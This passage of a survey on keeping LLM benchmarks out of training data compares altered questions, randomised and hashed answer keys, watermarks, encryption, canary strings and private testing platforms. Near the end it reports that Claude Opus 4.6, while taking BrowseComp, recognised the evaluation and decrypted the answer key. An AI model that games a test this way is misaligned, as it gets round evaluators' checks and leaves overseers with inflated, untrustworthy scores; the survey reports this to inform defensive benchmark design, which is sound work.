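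| Dataset | No fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on originals | Fine-tuned on altered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 78.7% | 91.9% | 37.7% |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 63.6% | 67.3% | 41.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 36.3% | 49.1% | 39.9% |
| RACE (reading comprehension) | 76.6% | 89.3% | 83.8% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 20.7% | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| HumanEval | 74.0% | 80.2% | 72.9% |

The average drop is 17.7 points, but ARC-Challenge and MedQA account for three quarters of it. On MATH, training on the altered problems still raised accuracy by 13.8 points, compared with 17.8 for the originals. The two older methods, adapted to these tasks, each lowered the average by less than 2 points, while adding five random tokens to the end of each question lowered it by 2.7.

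The effect carried over to eight other models, though unevenly. Qwen3-14B's score on MMLU-Pro dropped from 55.6% to 16.5%, but appending random tokens lowered it to 12.3%, so at least some of the damage doesn't depend on careful rewriting.

Cleaning the text did not remove the protection. Zhao and colleagues tried lowercasing, stripping punctuation and whitespace, paraphrasing, and adversarial training, which worked best but still left the altered text harmful to train on. This is evidence against Al-Lawati and colleagues' claim that paraphrasing easily defeats such changes. Full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights as pre-training does, weakened the protection more than most lighter methods.

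Mixing in clean data did not help much either, unlike with Huang's images. When only a fifth of the training questions were altered and the rest were clean questions from a similar dataset, ARC-Challenge accuracy still fell from 91.2% to 40.8%. The altered questions therefore damage the model as well as withholding information from it. It is unknown whether they would also do so in pre-training. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned on at most 1,200 questions per dataset, whereas a benchmark that a crawler picks up is a tiny part of a corpus of trillions of tokens.

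Liu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *ExpShield*, came closer to the goal of preventing contamination by trying to stop a model from memorizing one particular text without making the model worse at anything else. Their most effective version inserts invisible characters into words that a language model predicts poorly, because they found that memorization depends mostly on those words. For example, a zero-width space inside "language" is invisible on a web page, but it makes GPT-2's tokenizer split the word into four tokens instead of one.

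The effect was measured by how well an attacker could tell which texts a model had trained on, with 0.5 meaning guessing and 1 meaning perfect detection. The score fell from 0.95 to 0.55 for a GPT-2 model prepared to leak more than usual, and from 0.99 to 0.63 for Llama-2-7B. These results required adding up to one token for every token in the original text.

Adding invisible characters to a test question would leave it valid, since an evaluator can delete them before testing the model. But a developer can also delete them before training. Liu and colleagues assume that most developers won't bother, which may be right for careless scraping but not for deliberate cheating. Another limitation is that they measure how well a model predicts the text, and a model could learn a question's answer without being able to recite the question.

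### Scores on the released items

All of these methods except ExpShield aim to make the trained model do badly on new, unaltered questions, which means lowering $\Delta A_H$, the change in accuracy on held-out questions. A benchmark instead needs $\Delta A_R$, the change in accuracy on the released questions, to stay close to zero.

The older methods may even raise $\Delta A_R$. Java and colleagues require high accuracy on the altered training data so that the trainer will not suspect anything. Suppose somebody published a sentiment test with an exclamation mark added after each positive review. A model trained on this file could get a perfect score by checking only for the exclamation mark. The evaluator could instead test the model on the reviews without the added marks, but would have to keep those secret, which would make the benchmark private.

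An altered question may also be easier or harder than the original. Human and AI raters gave TextCloak's questions 2.91 out of 3 for usability, close to the originals' 2.99, but they judged only whether a person could still answer them. In one MATH problem, the rewriter inserted "After locating the other endpoint". This barely changes the meaning, but it names an intermediate step, so a model that would have missed that step might now solve the problem. Zhao and colleagues did not compare models' scores on the two versions.

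### Rewording a benchmark after it has leaked

Altered text can also be used to test models that have already trained on the original benchmark. This is useful because new questions are expensive. Sun and colleagues report that the 448 questions in GPQA, a science benchmark written by experts, cost more than $120,000. They compared 20 ways of updating a benchmark, from adding typing errors to having a language model write new questions on the same topic.

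Earlier studies had mostly compared average scores, which can hide large changes. If a model gets questions 1 and 2 right in the original and questions 4 and 5 right in the new version, its average is the same but the test has changed. Sun and colleagues therefore compare results question by question. Let $R(M, D)$ be the list of right and wrong answers that model $M$ gives on benchmark $D$, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. $D^S$ is the updated benchmark, $M^D$ is the model after training on the original, and $H$ is the share of questions on which two lists differ:

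$$\text{Fidelity} = 1 - H\big(R(M, D),\, R(M, D^S)\big)$$

$$\text{Resistance} = 1 - H\big(R(M, D^S),\, R(M^D, D^S)\big)$$

Fidelity is high if a clean model gets the same questions right in the original and new versions. Resistance is high if training on the original doesn't change a model's answers to the new version.

An item from ARC-Challenge shows how fidelity and resistance can conflict. The original asks for the products of the reaction HCl + NaOH. An updating method called analysis extension changes the question to how the products compare with those of other acid-base reactions. Suppose that a clean model can name the products, salt and water, but can't make the comparison. It gets the original right and the new version wrong, so fidelity for this item is 0. Training on the original doesn't help it make the comparison, so it gets the new version wrong both before and after training,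 and resistance is 1. Adding only a typing error to the original would preserve fidelity but lower resistance, because a model that could already answer the question would still get it right, but so would one that had only memorized the answer.

Sun and colleagues chose ten models with 3 to 34 billion parameters that had passed three contamination checks on all five benchmarks. They then contaminated the models by deliberately training them on the test. The table gives average results for some of the methods, with resistance measured after this training.

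| Update | ARC-Challenge fidelity | ARC-Challenge resistance | MMLU fidelity | MMLU resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.870 | 1.000 | 0.852 |
| Typing errors | 0.913 | 0.878 | 0.927 | 0.854 |
| Translation into Chinese and back | 0.885 | 0.896 | 0.872 | 0.865 |
| MPA (six changes combined) | 0.719 | 0.912 | 0.686 | 0.889 |
| Analysis extension | 0.763 | 0.974 | 0.666 | 0.964 |

MPA adds context, rewords the question and its options, adds wrong options and reorders the options. On MMLU, it prevented contamination from changing about 4% of the answers, but changed a clean model's result on 31% of the questions. It can also make the reference answer wrong. For example, MPA restricted the TruthfulQA question "At what age can you vote?" to the United States, so the original answer no longer fit.

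None of the 16 methods that try to preserve a question's meaning was significantly more resistant than the unchanged benchmark on every test. The four methods that write new questions were more resistant on both benchmarks where Sun and colleagues tried them, but some of the answers, which a language model also writes, were incorrect. Someone would have to check every item, which removes much of the saving.

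Translation into Chinese was an apparent exception on RepliQA, a set of questions about invented people and places. It had a fidelity of 0.962 and a resistance of 0.959, compared with a resistance of 0.597 for the unchanged test. But nearly every method had a fidelity above 0.95 on this benchmark, probably because clean models got almost all the questions wrong in any version. Both measures are higher when a model always misses a question, although such a question can't reveal differences between models. Resistance also counts every changed answer, including those changed by the unrelated examples in the milder contamination test.

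An updated benchmark is also plaintext, so it can leak too. A publisher could use the rewording to add a watermark that reveals later training on the benchmark, but the watermark doesn't prevent that training.

### Why a useful question can be learned

None of these studies found readable text that is both a valid test and useless for training a large model. For text released with its answers, there is a basic reason to doubt that anyone will, at least where a developer trains on it deliberately. Suppose that a model gives the correct answer token a probability of $p$. Training changes the model's score $z$ for that token according to the gradient

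$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z} = p - 1$$

If a model gives the correct letter a probability $p$ of 0.99, the gradient on that letter's score is only −0.01 and the model learns almost nothing. Huang's noise creates this situation. But a question that every model answers correctly with near certainty can't be used to distinguish strong models from weak ones. If $p$ is 0.25, the gradient is −0.75, and a training step raises the letter's score. A model can learn most from the questions it gets wrong, and a test needs such questions to be informative.

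This argument is based on the loss function, not on an experiment, and it does not rule out that altering the text protects against accidental training. A single pass over an altered question in a huge corpus might have no measurable effect on the model. To test this, researchers would have to mix altered questions and their answers into a pre-training run, then score the model on those same questions. They would also have to check, using models that were not trained on the questions, that the altered versions still test the same ability as the originals.

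Computing the gradient requires knowing which token is correct, so a publisher who wants to keep the questions readable can try to hide the answers instead.

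## Publishing the questions while hashing or randomising the answers

Some benchmark designs publish the questions in plaintext and protect only the answer key. For each question, CapBencher publishes one answer drawn at random from several correct ones, so a suspiciously high score shows that a model has memorized the key. Hashmarks publishes a hash of each answer, which lets anyone check a guess without directly revealing the answer.

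### One published answer out of several

*How Can I Publish My LLM Benchmark Without Giving the True Answers* (Ishida, Lodkaew and Yamane, 2025) explains its design with the question "What is 3 times 6?" and the added instruction "Randomly add 1 or subtract 1 from your answer." Both 17 and 19 are now correct, and the curator publishes one of them at random, say 19. Anyone who sees the published answer can tell that the true answer is 18 or 20, but not which. Hiding the true answer matters little for a question this easy, but it matters for questions that few people can answer. The design was first called PhishBencher and was renamed *CapBencher* in the ICML 2026 version.

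A curator who doesn't mind revealing the true answers can randomize an extra step instead. The question might ask the model to write either "apple" or "orange" after its answer, and the key might contain "18 apple". With more options, a correct answer is less likely to match the key. If the model has to add 1, 5, 10 or 15 to its result, four answers are correct and the key contains one of them.

The method also works for other questions with a definite answer, but not for essays. For a multiple-choice question, for example, a curator could ask for the letter just before or just after the correct option, treating A as the letter after D.

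### The cap on honest accuracy

Suppose that a question has $k$ correct answers and the curator publishes one of them, $Z$, with equal probability for each. A model that hasn't seen the key gives an answer $g$ that doesn't depend on the curator's draw. The probability of a match is therefore

$$P(g = Z) = \sum_{z} P(g = z)\,P(Z = z) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{z} P(g = z) \;\le\; \frac{1}{k}$$

where the sums cover the $k$ correct answers. The model reaches $1/k$ if it always gives one of them. It doesn't need to be good at choosing at random. A model that always adds 1 still matches half the time on average, because the curator's coin supplies the randomness. Ishida and colleagues call this ceiling the Bayes accuracy. It is 50% with two answers and 25% with four.

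If the curator makes a separate draw for each of $n$ questions, a perfect honest model's number of matches follows a binomial distribution. For a model with $s$ matches, the p-value is the probability that a perfect honest model would get at least that many:

$$p = \sum_{i=s}^{n} \binom{n}{i} \left(\frac{1}{k}\right)^{i} \left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)^{n-i}$$

If a benchmark has 1,000 questions with two equally likely answers each, a perfect model that hasn't trained on the published answers would match 500 of them on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1000 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 15.8$. A score of 56%, or 560 matches, is 3.8 standard deviations above that average and has a p-value of about 0.00008. Any score of 55% or more would give a p-value below 0.001.

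The p-value is the chance that an uncontaminated model would score this high, not the chance that this particular model is uncontaminated, which also depends on how common contamination is. If a curator tests 100 uncontaminated models with a threshold of 0.001, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 10%. Running one model ten times on the same 1,000 questions doesn't give 10,000 independent trials, because a model that always adds 1 would match the same published answers every time.

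### Detection in practice

Ishida and colleagues continued pre-training models on rewritten benchmarks, including the random answers, and applied the binomial test during training. They detected the contamination across various models, datasets and training methods. A model with 14 billion parameters exceeded the cap after fewer passes through the data than one with 3 billion. Lowering the cap also tended to reduce the passes needed, but made it harder to track differences in ability.

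The test still worked on models trained on translations of the benchmark and tested in the original language, especially if the two languages were similar. A filter that searches for shared strings would miss such translations.

Another experiment simulated a developer who repeatedly submits models to a private leaderboard. Software combined existing models, kept the combinations that scored best, and repeated the process. On some tasks the resulting models scored above 50%, which showed that they had adapted to the leaderboard's particular random answers. The organizer can then rank the models by the true answers, which the leaderboard never used, instead of writing a second test.

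CapBencher detects training on the published answer key but doesn't prevent it. The file is ordinary text, and a model can memorise the randomised answers as easily as the original ones.

The alarm can also miss a great deal of cheating by weaker models. Suppose a model can really solve a share $a$ of the questions and has memorized the published answers to a share $m$, chosen independently of which ones it can solve. Its expected score is

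$$m + (1 - m)\,\frac{a}{k}$$

With $a = 0.6$, $m = 0.25$ and $k = 2$, the model's score is 47.5%. This doesn't trigger the alarm because it is below the 50% expected of a perfect honest model. Anyone who doubled the score to estimate the model's ability would conclude that it solves 95% of the questions, when it actually solves 60%.

Some of these models could reveal their training by reciting test items. The base models in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* wrote out other test items together with their answers. A model that wrote out CapBencher questions with many of the random answers from the key would almost certainly have seen the key, even if it scored below the cap.

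### Rankings and precision

Ishida and colleagues compared scores on the original and rewritten versions of nine benchmarks, including GSM8K, MMLU and GPQA, to test whether the rewritten versions still rank models correctly. They report a Kendall's tau of 0.96, which means that about 98% of pairs of models kept their order, assuming no ties. The randomisation affects the ranking most when two models have similar scores.

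They also give a formula for estimating a model's original accuracy from its capped score, and describe the variance of this estimate as "slightly higher". For strong models, the increase is large. If wrong answers never match the key by luck, an honest model that solves a share $a$ of the questions has an expected score of $a/k$. Multiplying the score by $k$ gives an unbiased estimate of $a$, with variance

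$$\frac{a(k - a)}{n} \qquad \text{instead of} \qquad \frac{a(1 - a)}{n}$$

The table shows the resulting standard errors for 1,000 questions and one answer per question.

| True accuracy | Ordinary key | 50% cap | 25% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 points | 2.3 points | 3.3 points |
| 80% | 1.3 points | 3.1 points | 5.1 points |
| 95% | 0.7 points | 3.2 points | 5.4 points |

If a model's true accuracy is 80%, a benchmark that caps scores at 50% needs six times as many questions to measure it as precisely as one with an ordinary answer key, and 21 times as many if it is 95%.

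Suppose two honest models solve 80% and 78% of the same 1,000 questions. If each chooses its random answers independently, this randomness alone gives the estimated difference a standard error of about 4 points, so the weaker model would score higher roughly three times in ten. Averaging over many runs would help if the models varied their choices between runs, but not if they always added 1.

A curator can keep most of the precision by randomizing only some of the items. *DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaced a tenth of a test's questions with marked ones. Each marked question contains one of several odd phrases, such as "Trust your intuition-select one!", and its published answer is the option the curator randomly assigned to that phrase. A model trained on the file learns to choose that option whenever the phrase appears.

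The curator checks which option the model chooses most often for each phrase. With ten options, a clean model has a one in ten chance of favouring the assigned one, so the number of matching phrases follows a binomial distribution, as in CapBencher. Cheng and colleagues trained five models for one pass on part of MMLU-Pro, using eight phrases. The trained models matched at least seven of the eight, and the clean ones at most one. The probability of a clean model matching seven or more is about 0.00007%. However, the other 90% of the answers are in plaintext, and a developer who noticed the phrases could delete the marked questions.

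### Watermarks in the questions

A watermark randomises the wording of the questions and leaves the answers unchanged. In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) had a language model reword every question before publication. For each new token, the software uses a secret key and the previous two tokens to select a random half of the vocabulary, called the green list, and makes the model more likely to choose a green token. In one example, 73% of the tokens in the reworded question were green.

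To test a suspect model, the curator feeds it the published questions and records the token it ranks as most likely at each position. A model that hasn't trained on the questions should predict green tokens about half the time. A higher share suggests that it has learned the watermarked wording, and a binomial test again gives the p-value.

Sander and colleagues trained models with one billion parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens, inserting three watermarked benchmarks up to 16 times. The table gives the p-value and the gain in accuracy, which was measured with a different prompt format from the leaked one. The MMLU column is for a sample of 5,000 questions.

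| Times inserted | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MMLU sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No gain, p = 0.5 | No gain, p = 0.5 | No gain, p = 0.13 |
| 4 | +4.3 points, p = 0.001 | +3.1 points, p = 0.06 | +5.1 points, p = 0.000002 |
| 8 | +9.5 points, p = 0.000003 | +9.9 points, p = 0.00003 | +10.2 points, p below 10⁻¹² |
| 16 | +18.2 points, p below 10⁻¹² | +24.9 points, p below 10⁻¹² | +23.5 points, p below 10⁻¹² |

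The test detected every gain of more than 4 points, but the 3-point gain on ARC-Challenge gave only weak evidence. That benchmark had the least text, 64,000 tokens, compared with 325,000 for the MMLU sample. Unlike CapBencher's alarm, the watermark can reveal contamination in a weak model, because detection doesn't require a score above a ceiling.

Watermarking questions by rewording them requires more access to the model than CapBencher and DyePack, which need only its answers. The curator needs the model's predictions at every position in the question, and so must either have the weights or rely on the developer to run the test. Rewording can also damage questions. Some mathematics problems stopped making sense when an 8-billion-parameter model reworded them, although a 70-billion-parameter model fixed some of these failures. On the MMLU sample, rewording raised a small Llama model's accuracy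 from 38% to 42% even without a watermark.

The method is meant to detect accidental contamination. Sander and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could avoid training the model to reproduce the watermarked wording by rewording the questions again or computing the training loss only on the answers.

Watermarking also suits some benchmarks better than others. Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025) found in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* that it worked well on books and encyclopedia articles but poorly on code, because most changes of wording would break the program. They also found that some secret keys give misleading p-values on clean text, since certain word sequences are common in any language. They tried 50 keys for each set-up, chose the one with the most reliable p-values, and checked it on 1.5 million Wikipedia documents. CapBencher doesn't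 need this check because its coin tosses don't depend on language.

A related method is more sensitive. Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025), in *STAMP Your Content*, made several reworded copies of each benchmark, each with a different watermark key, then published one copy and kept the rest secret. A model that hasn't trained on the public copy should assign about the same probability to all of them. To test this, the researchers further trained a one-billion-parameter model on 6.7 billion tokens that included the public copies of four benchmarks, once each. Each benchmark made up less than 0.001% of the text. The p-values ranged from 0.0007 for MMLU to 0.000007 for GSM8K, compared with 0.31 to 0.54 for the model without this training. The curator needs the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide in full.

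### Whether later training hides the evidence

After a model has seen a test, developers usually train it further before release. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) examined how this later training affects the evidence that a model has seen a test. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on clean data and half the questions from six reasoning tests, with worked solutions from a stronger model. Its average accuracy was 47.2%, compared with 38.4% after fine-tuning on clean data alone.

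Wang and colleagues then tested ten methods for detecting which questions the model had trained on. They scored each method by AUROC, on which 50% means guessing and 100% means perfect separation of those questions from the others. The best method scored 89.1%. A simpler one, based on the probability the model assigned to its own responses, scored 75.5%.

Reinforcement learning on clean questions reduced these scores to 80.1% and 61.3%. The model's accuracy was still 45.6%, about 5 points higher than that of a model given the same reinforcement learning after clean fine-tuning. A developer could therefore weaken the evidence unintentionally and keep much of the benefit. Wang and colleagues traced the effect to clipping, a common safeguard that limits how much one training step can change the model. Without clipping, the simpler method's score fell by only 2.2 points.

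Detection was even harder when they contaminated models that already reasoned well. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's score on the six tests rose from 59.8% to 69.2%, while the ten detection methods scored between 49% and 66%. The model had also become more confident on similar questions it hadn't seen, so these looked like the ones it had seen.

None of the ten methods uses a signal planted in advance, so the results don't directly show how well a watermark would survive. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), which traces models trained on another model's watermarked judgments, is more encouraging. After 1,024 further steps of ordinary fine-tuning, its measure of the watermark's effect had fallen only from 43.6 to 39.2 on GSM8K and from 64.9 to 58.4 on SVAMP, another set of arithmetic problems. But those judgments carry a different kind of planted signal, and a watermark in benchmark questions might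 not last as well.

*The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) reports that testing only the base model can miss the full effect of contamination, because leaked material resurfaces during post-training. Supervised fine-tuning raised scores only on the contaminated benchmark, and raised them more in larger models. A curator therefore has reason to test both the base model and the finished one.

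CapBencher's test is harder to fool in one respect. It uses the score itself, so it can still detect contamination after later training if the score stays above the cap. But it would miss the kind of contamination that Wang and colleagues studied. A stronger model that solved the rewritten questions would make its own random choices, and a model trained on those solutions would match the published answers no more than half the time.

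### Hashed answers

Hashmarks tries to keep the answers away from trainers in the first place. Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, proposed it for tests on dangerous subjects such as bioterrorism, where a readable answer key would itself be a risk. It relies on a cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into a string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, but there is no practical way to calculate the text from the string. For a question $q$ with answer $a$, the curator publishes $q$ and

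$$h = H(q, a)$$

To check a model's answer $\hat a$, an evaluator computes $H(q, \hat a)$ and compares it with $h$. If they match, the answer is right. Websites check passwords in much the same way.

The question serves as a salt, extra text that makes the same answer produce a different string for each question. Without it, the answers to a four-option test would produce only four strings, and an attacker could decode the whole answer key by hashing four letters, rather than having to hash the options again for every question.

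Bricman also recommends a deliberately slow hash. With the suggested settings of 128 passes and 100 MiB of memory, one core of an ordinary processor computes about one hash per minute. This barely inconveniences someone checking a single answer, but it can make a long search require a lot of computing time.

To check quality, several experts write questions and hash their answers before sending both to an auditor. The auditor passes each expert the others' questions, collects a second set of hashed answers, and keeps the questions on which enough experts agree. The auditor never needs to see an answer in plaintext.

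Answers have to match exactly, because changing a single character changes the whole hash. If one expert writes "sulfuric acid" and another "sulphuric acid", they appear to disagree. A model that answers "Lima." with a full stop would fail a question whose hashed answer is "Lima", unless everyone first applies the same rule for cleaning up answers. Bricman therefore wants questions with narrow, unambiguous answers, such as the standard name of a chemical. The format can't be used for essays, proofs or most programming tasks, where many different answers are right.

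### Guessing a hashed answer

A hash protects an answer only if there are too many possible answers to try. Bricman notes that anyone can decode a yes-or-no answer by hashing both words. The table gives the longest time a search could take at one hash per minute on one core, assuming the attacker knows every possible answer. The attacker never needs to test the last candidate, because it must be right if all the others are wrong.

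| Possible answers | Hashes needed at most | Time on one core |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | 1 minute |
| Four options | 3 | 3 minutes |
| Whole numbers from 0 to 999 | 999 | 17 hours |
| A list of 100,000 chemical names | 99,999 | 69 days |

An attacker would need at most 42,126 hashes to recover the answers to all 14,042 questions in MMLU, which would take up to 11 hours on a 64-core machine. Evaluating one model honestly would take almost 4 hours on the same machine. A slower hash would delay the evaluator and the attacker by the same factor, so the protection depends on the number of plausible answers.

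Language models reduce that number. A model that answers correctly only 5% of the time has a 99.4% chance of producing the right answer at least once in 100 independent attempts, and the hash shows which attempt was right. The search through 100,000 chemical names then takes less than two hours instead of 69 days.

Bricman acknowledges this weakness but argues that such a model already had some of the knowledge, and that the aim is to make recovery unattractive, not impossible. This defence is reasonable for a test of dangerous knowledge but less convincing for an ordinary benchmark, where an attacker could use the recovered answers to raise a score from 5% to nearly 100%.

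Hashing is still useful against accidental contamination, because a crawler that collects the file gets the questions and a list of meaningless strings. A CRD, by contrast, contains the answers in plaintext, and a CapBencher key contains either the true answers or values close to them.

### Training on public questions without the key

A developer may not need the answer key to train on a test. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on test questions without reference answers. The model answers each question 64 times, and the most common answer counts as correct. Reinforcement learning then rewards responses that agree with it. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which they trained on each test separately.

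| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 12.9% | 40.2% |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 35.6% | 68.1% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 46.7% | 83.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 29.1% | 27.7% |

The results were close to those from training on the same questions with the true answers. Zuo and colleagues also found that training on one benchmark improved scores on the others, so the model had gained some general skill rather than only memorising answers. Its score would still be hard to compare with that of a model that hadn't practised on the test.

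The method depends on the model being right often enough. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, analysed the case of two possible answers. If each of $m$ responses is independently right with probability $\rho > 1/2$, then

$$P(\text{majority wrong}) \le e^{-2m(\rho - 1/2)^2}$$

With 64 responses, the majority is wrong less than 0.6% of the time when $\rho = 0.7$ and more than 99.4% of the time when $\rho = 0.3$. More responses make the vote steadier, but if the model favours the wrong answer, the trainer needs outside information to correct it.

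Hashed and randomised answer keys can both still provide a reward signal for training. A trainer can check the model's most common answers against a published hash and reward the one that matches, even if the model gave it only twice in 64 attempts. Each distinct answer needs hashing only once, so a slow hash wouldn't add much computation to training. With CapBencher's randomised key, a trainer who sees 19 can ignore all of the model's answers except 18 and 20.

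CapBencher's alarm wouldn't detect developers training a model on answers they have worked out themselves. The model would learn that 3 times 6 is 18, not that the published answer is 19. Its score could rise to 50% but wouldn't be expected to go higher, because the cap limits how often a model can match the coin tosses, regardless of how it learned to solve the questions. To prevent this kind of training, a publisher would have to restrict access to the questions as well.

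## Encrypted files and sealed test environments

A publisher can write benchmark questions in ordinary text and keep them locked until someone runs the test. If the publisher encrypts the file and posts the password beside it, crawlers can't read the questions, but people still can. A sealed test environment also hides the questions from the model's developer, because the test runs on a machine where the developer can't see the questions and the publisher can't see the model.

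### Encrypted downloads with a published password

*Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues, 2023) advises benchmark makers to put test data in a password-protected archive, such as a zip file, and to post the password next to it. The paper calls this encryption "with a public key", meaning only that everyone can read the key. A crawler that downloads the archive gets scrambled bytes. Researchers use the password to recover the original text before testing a model, so the encryption doesn't affect its score.

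Some crawlers unpack archives automatically, so compressing test files without a password doesn't protect them. Test items also leak through dataset websites, which often display them in an online viewer, and through papers that print the solved examples researchers put in their prompts. Jacovi and colleagues want both practices to stop, and recommend a licence that forbids adapted versions so that nobody may legally repost the decrypted questions.

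Their advice assumes that developers want clean test data and won't try to cheat. It also depends on nobody reposting the decrypted questions.

### Canary strings

A canary string is a long random string that benchmark makers put in their files so that developers can search for it and remove those files from their training data. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, introduced the practice in 2022, and its string was also meant to appear on pages discussing the benchmark. Many later benchmarks used an extended version of the same string, so a filter for the original would also catch them.

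The canary string has no effect unless developers filter for it, and it has turned up in many models. *reasons to care about canary strings* lists GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that Gemini 3 can output it reliably. A model can't reproduce a random string it has never seen, so these models were almost certainly trained on text that contained it.

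That text may have been a discussion of BIG-bench rather than the test itself. The evidence for GPT-4 is stronger. jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) quotes an experiment in which the base model reproduced large portions of the code for four of 19 benchmark tasks. Jacovi and colleagues also cite OpenAI's finding that contamination had made BIG-bench unusable for evaluating GPT-4.

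Google filters its training data by searching for the text of benchmark questions rather than for canary strings. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini argues that this is the stronger method because it catches copies that have lost the string. But Spiesberger and colleagues found that text filters miss most reworded questions, which a canary filter catches if the page still contains the string. The commenter would use both methods, which seems sensible because searching for one more string adds very little work.

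### A download portal that discourages scrapers

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, disclosed that about 250,000 transcripts from a study of deceptive behaviour in AI had ended up in Claude 4's training data. An early version of the model hallucinated details from the study's fictional scenarios. After the disclosure, the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner offered a bounty for a tool that would combine several protections against such leaks, and Dipika Khullar, Ed Turner and Roy Rinberg built easy-dataset-share.

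The tool lets a researcher set up a download page for free in under 30 minutes. Visitors have to pass Cloudflare Turnstile, a check meant to distinguish people from bots, before they can see the files. The page also has terms of service and a `robots.txt` file with a request for crawlers to stay away, and the download includes a canary string. Turner warns that the tool won't stop sophisticated scrapers, who can pay a service well under a cent to get past the check.

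| Protection | What it stops | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted file with a public password | Crawlers that collect readable text | Nobody training on the decrypted text or reposting it |
| Licence against adapted versions | Reposting by people who obey the licence | Respect for the licence, or enforcement |
| Canary string | Training by developers who filter for it | Developers using the filter, and copies keeping the string |
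| Turnstile check | Simple automated downloads | Scrapers not paying to get past it |
| `robots.txt` and terms of service | Crawlers whose operators follow them | The operators' good faith |

### BrowseComp and the decrypted answers

OpenAI used encryption and canaries together in BrowseComp, a test of agents that search the web. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), it has 1,266 questions that are hard to solve but have short, easily checked answers. Each entry comes with a canary that is also the decryption key, according to Inspect Evals' *BrowseComp*, the documentation for one public version of the test. Anyone who shares a working encrypted copy must therefore include the canary, but a decrypted copy can be used without it.

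Claude Opus 4.6 got past this protection while taking the test in early 2026. The OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that the model detected that it was being evaluated, identified the benchmark and decrypted the answers. OpenAI had designed the encryption so that any evaluator could undo it, which meant that an agent able to find the file and run code could undo it too.

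The known effect on scores was small. In the model's system card, a report on its abilities and safety, Anthropic describes a second search for unintended solutions. Anthropic found three more cases in the single-agent version and marked them wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. In the version with several cooperating agents, it found 11 cases, blocked the leaks and ran those problems again. The model still solved eight of them, so the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. These cases include other leaks besides decryption.

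Encryption can keep test questions out of training data, but here the model obtained answers during the test. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, call this acquired contamination and argue that benchmark makers can't rule it out in advance, because it depends on what a particular model does in a particular run. Evaluators usually prevent it by cutting off network access, but BrowseComp tests whether an agent can search the web, so its evaluators have to block known leaks and read the transcripts instead. Hashing the answers would have left the agent nothing readable to copy, but BrowseComp's grader is a language model that must be given the reference answer in plaintext.

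### Why testing through an API reveals the questions

Encrypting a benchmark's download doesn't protect the questions once an evaluator sends them to a closed model. The model runs on the provider's computers, which must receive the questions as readable text to process them. Encrypting the connection protects the questions only until they reach the provider.

A provider that receives test questions as prompts may store them and train on them. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a review in which 42% of the papers examined might have leaked test data to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 in this way, for a total of about 4.7 million items from 263 benchmarks. The evaluator can keep the reference answers private, but *TTRL* showed that a developer can train effectively on some tests without them. Even a provider that wants to exclude test questions may not recognize them among its customers'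 prompts.

Jacovi and colleagues advise researchers not to test a closed model until its provider offers to exclude their data from training. OpenAI began offering this for some API calls in March 2023. Google has relied on contracts and on systems that don't log prompts, according to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). Providers may well keep such promises, but evaluators can't check whether they do.

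Few providers would agree to hand over the model instead. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that the most advanced commercial models cost tens of millions of dollars to train. A leak could destroy that investment and let other people misuse the model.

### Five ways to run a private test

Rajore and colleagues built TRUCE, an open-source platform for testing models on private benchmarks. It supports five arrangements, which differ in who has to trust whom.

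| Arrangement | Who else can read the questions | Who else can read the weights |
|---|---|---|
| The test owner uses the model owner's API | The model owner | Nobody |
| The test owner runs an open model | Nobody | Everybody |
| A trusted host runs the test | The host | The host |
| Secure hardware runs the test | Nobody, if the hardware is sound | Nobody, if the hardware is sound |
| The two owners run a cryptographic protocol | Nobody | Nobody, though both know the model's architecture |

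They compared the last three by timing ten samples per language model on H100 graphics processors. The table shows the time per sample and, in the final column, how much data the two sides would exchange over the whole test.

| Model and test | Trusted host | Secure hardware | Cryptographic protocol | Data exchanged in the protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base on SST2 (sentiment) | 0.0014 s | 0.0016 s | 1.3 s | 1.4 TB |
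| Airavata on IndicXNLI (inference in Indian languages) | 0.0083 s | 0.0085 s | 12.2 s | 76 TB |
| Llama-2-7B on LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 0.0530 s | 0.0535 s | 12.3 s | 199 TB |

Secure hardware added about 1% to the running time of Llama-2-7B. The cryptographic protocol made the model about 230 times slower, so the 5,153 passages in LAMBADA would take almost 18 hours instead of under five minutes.

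### How secure hardware keeps both sides' secrets

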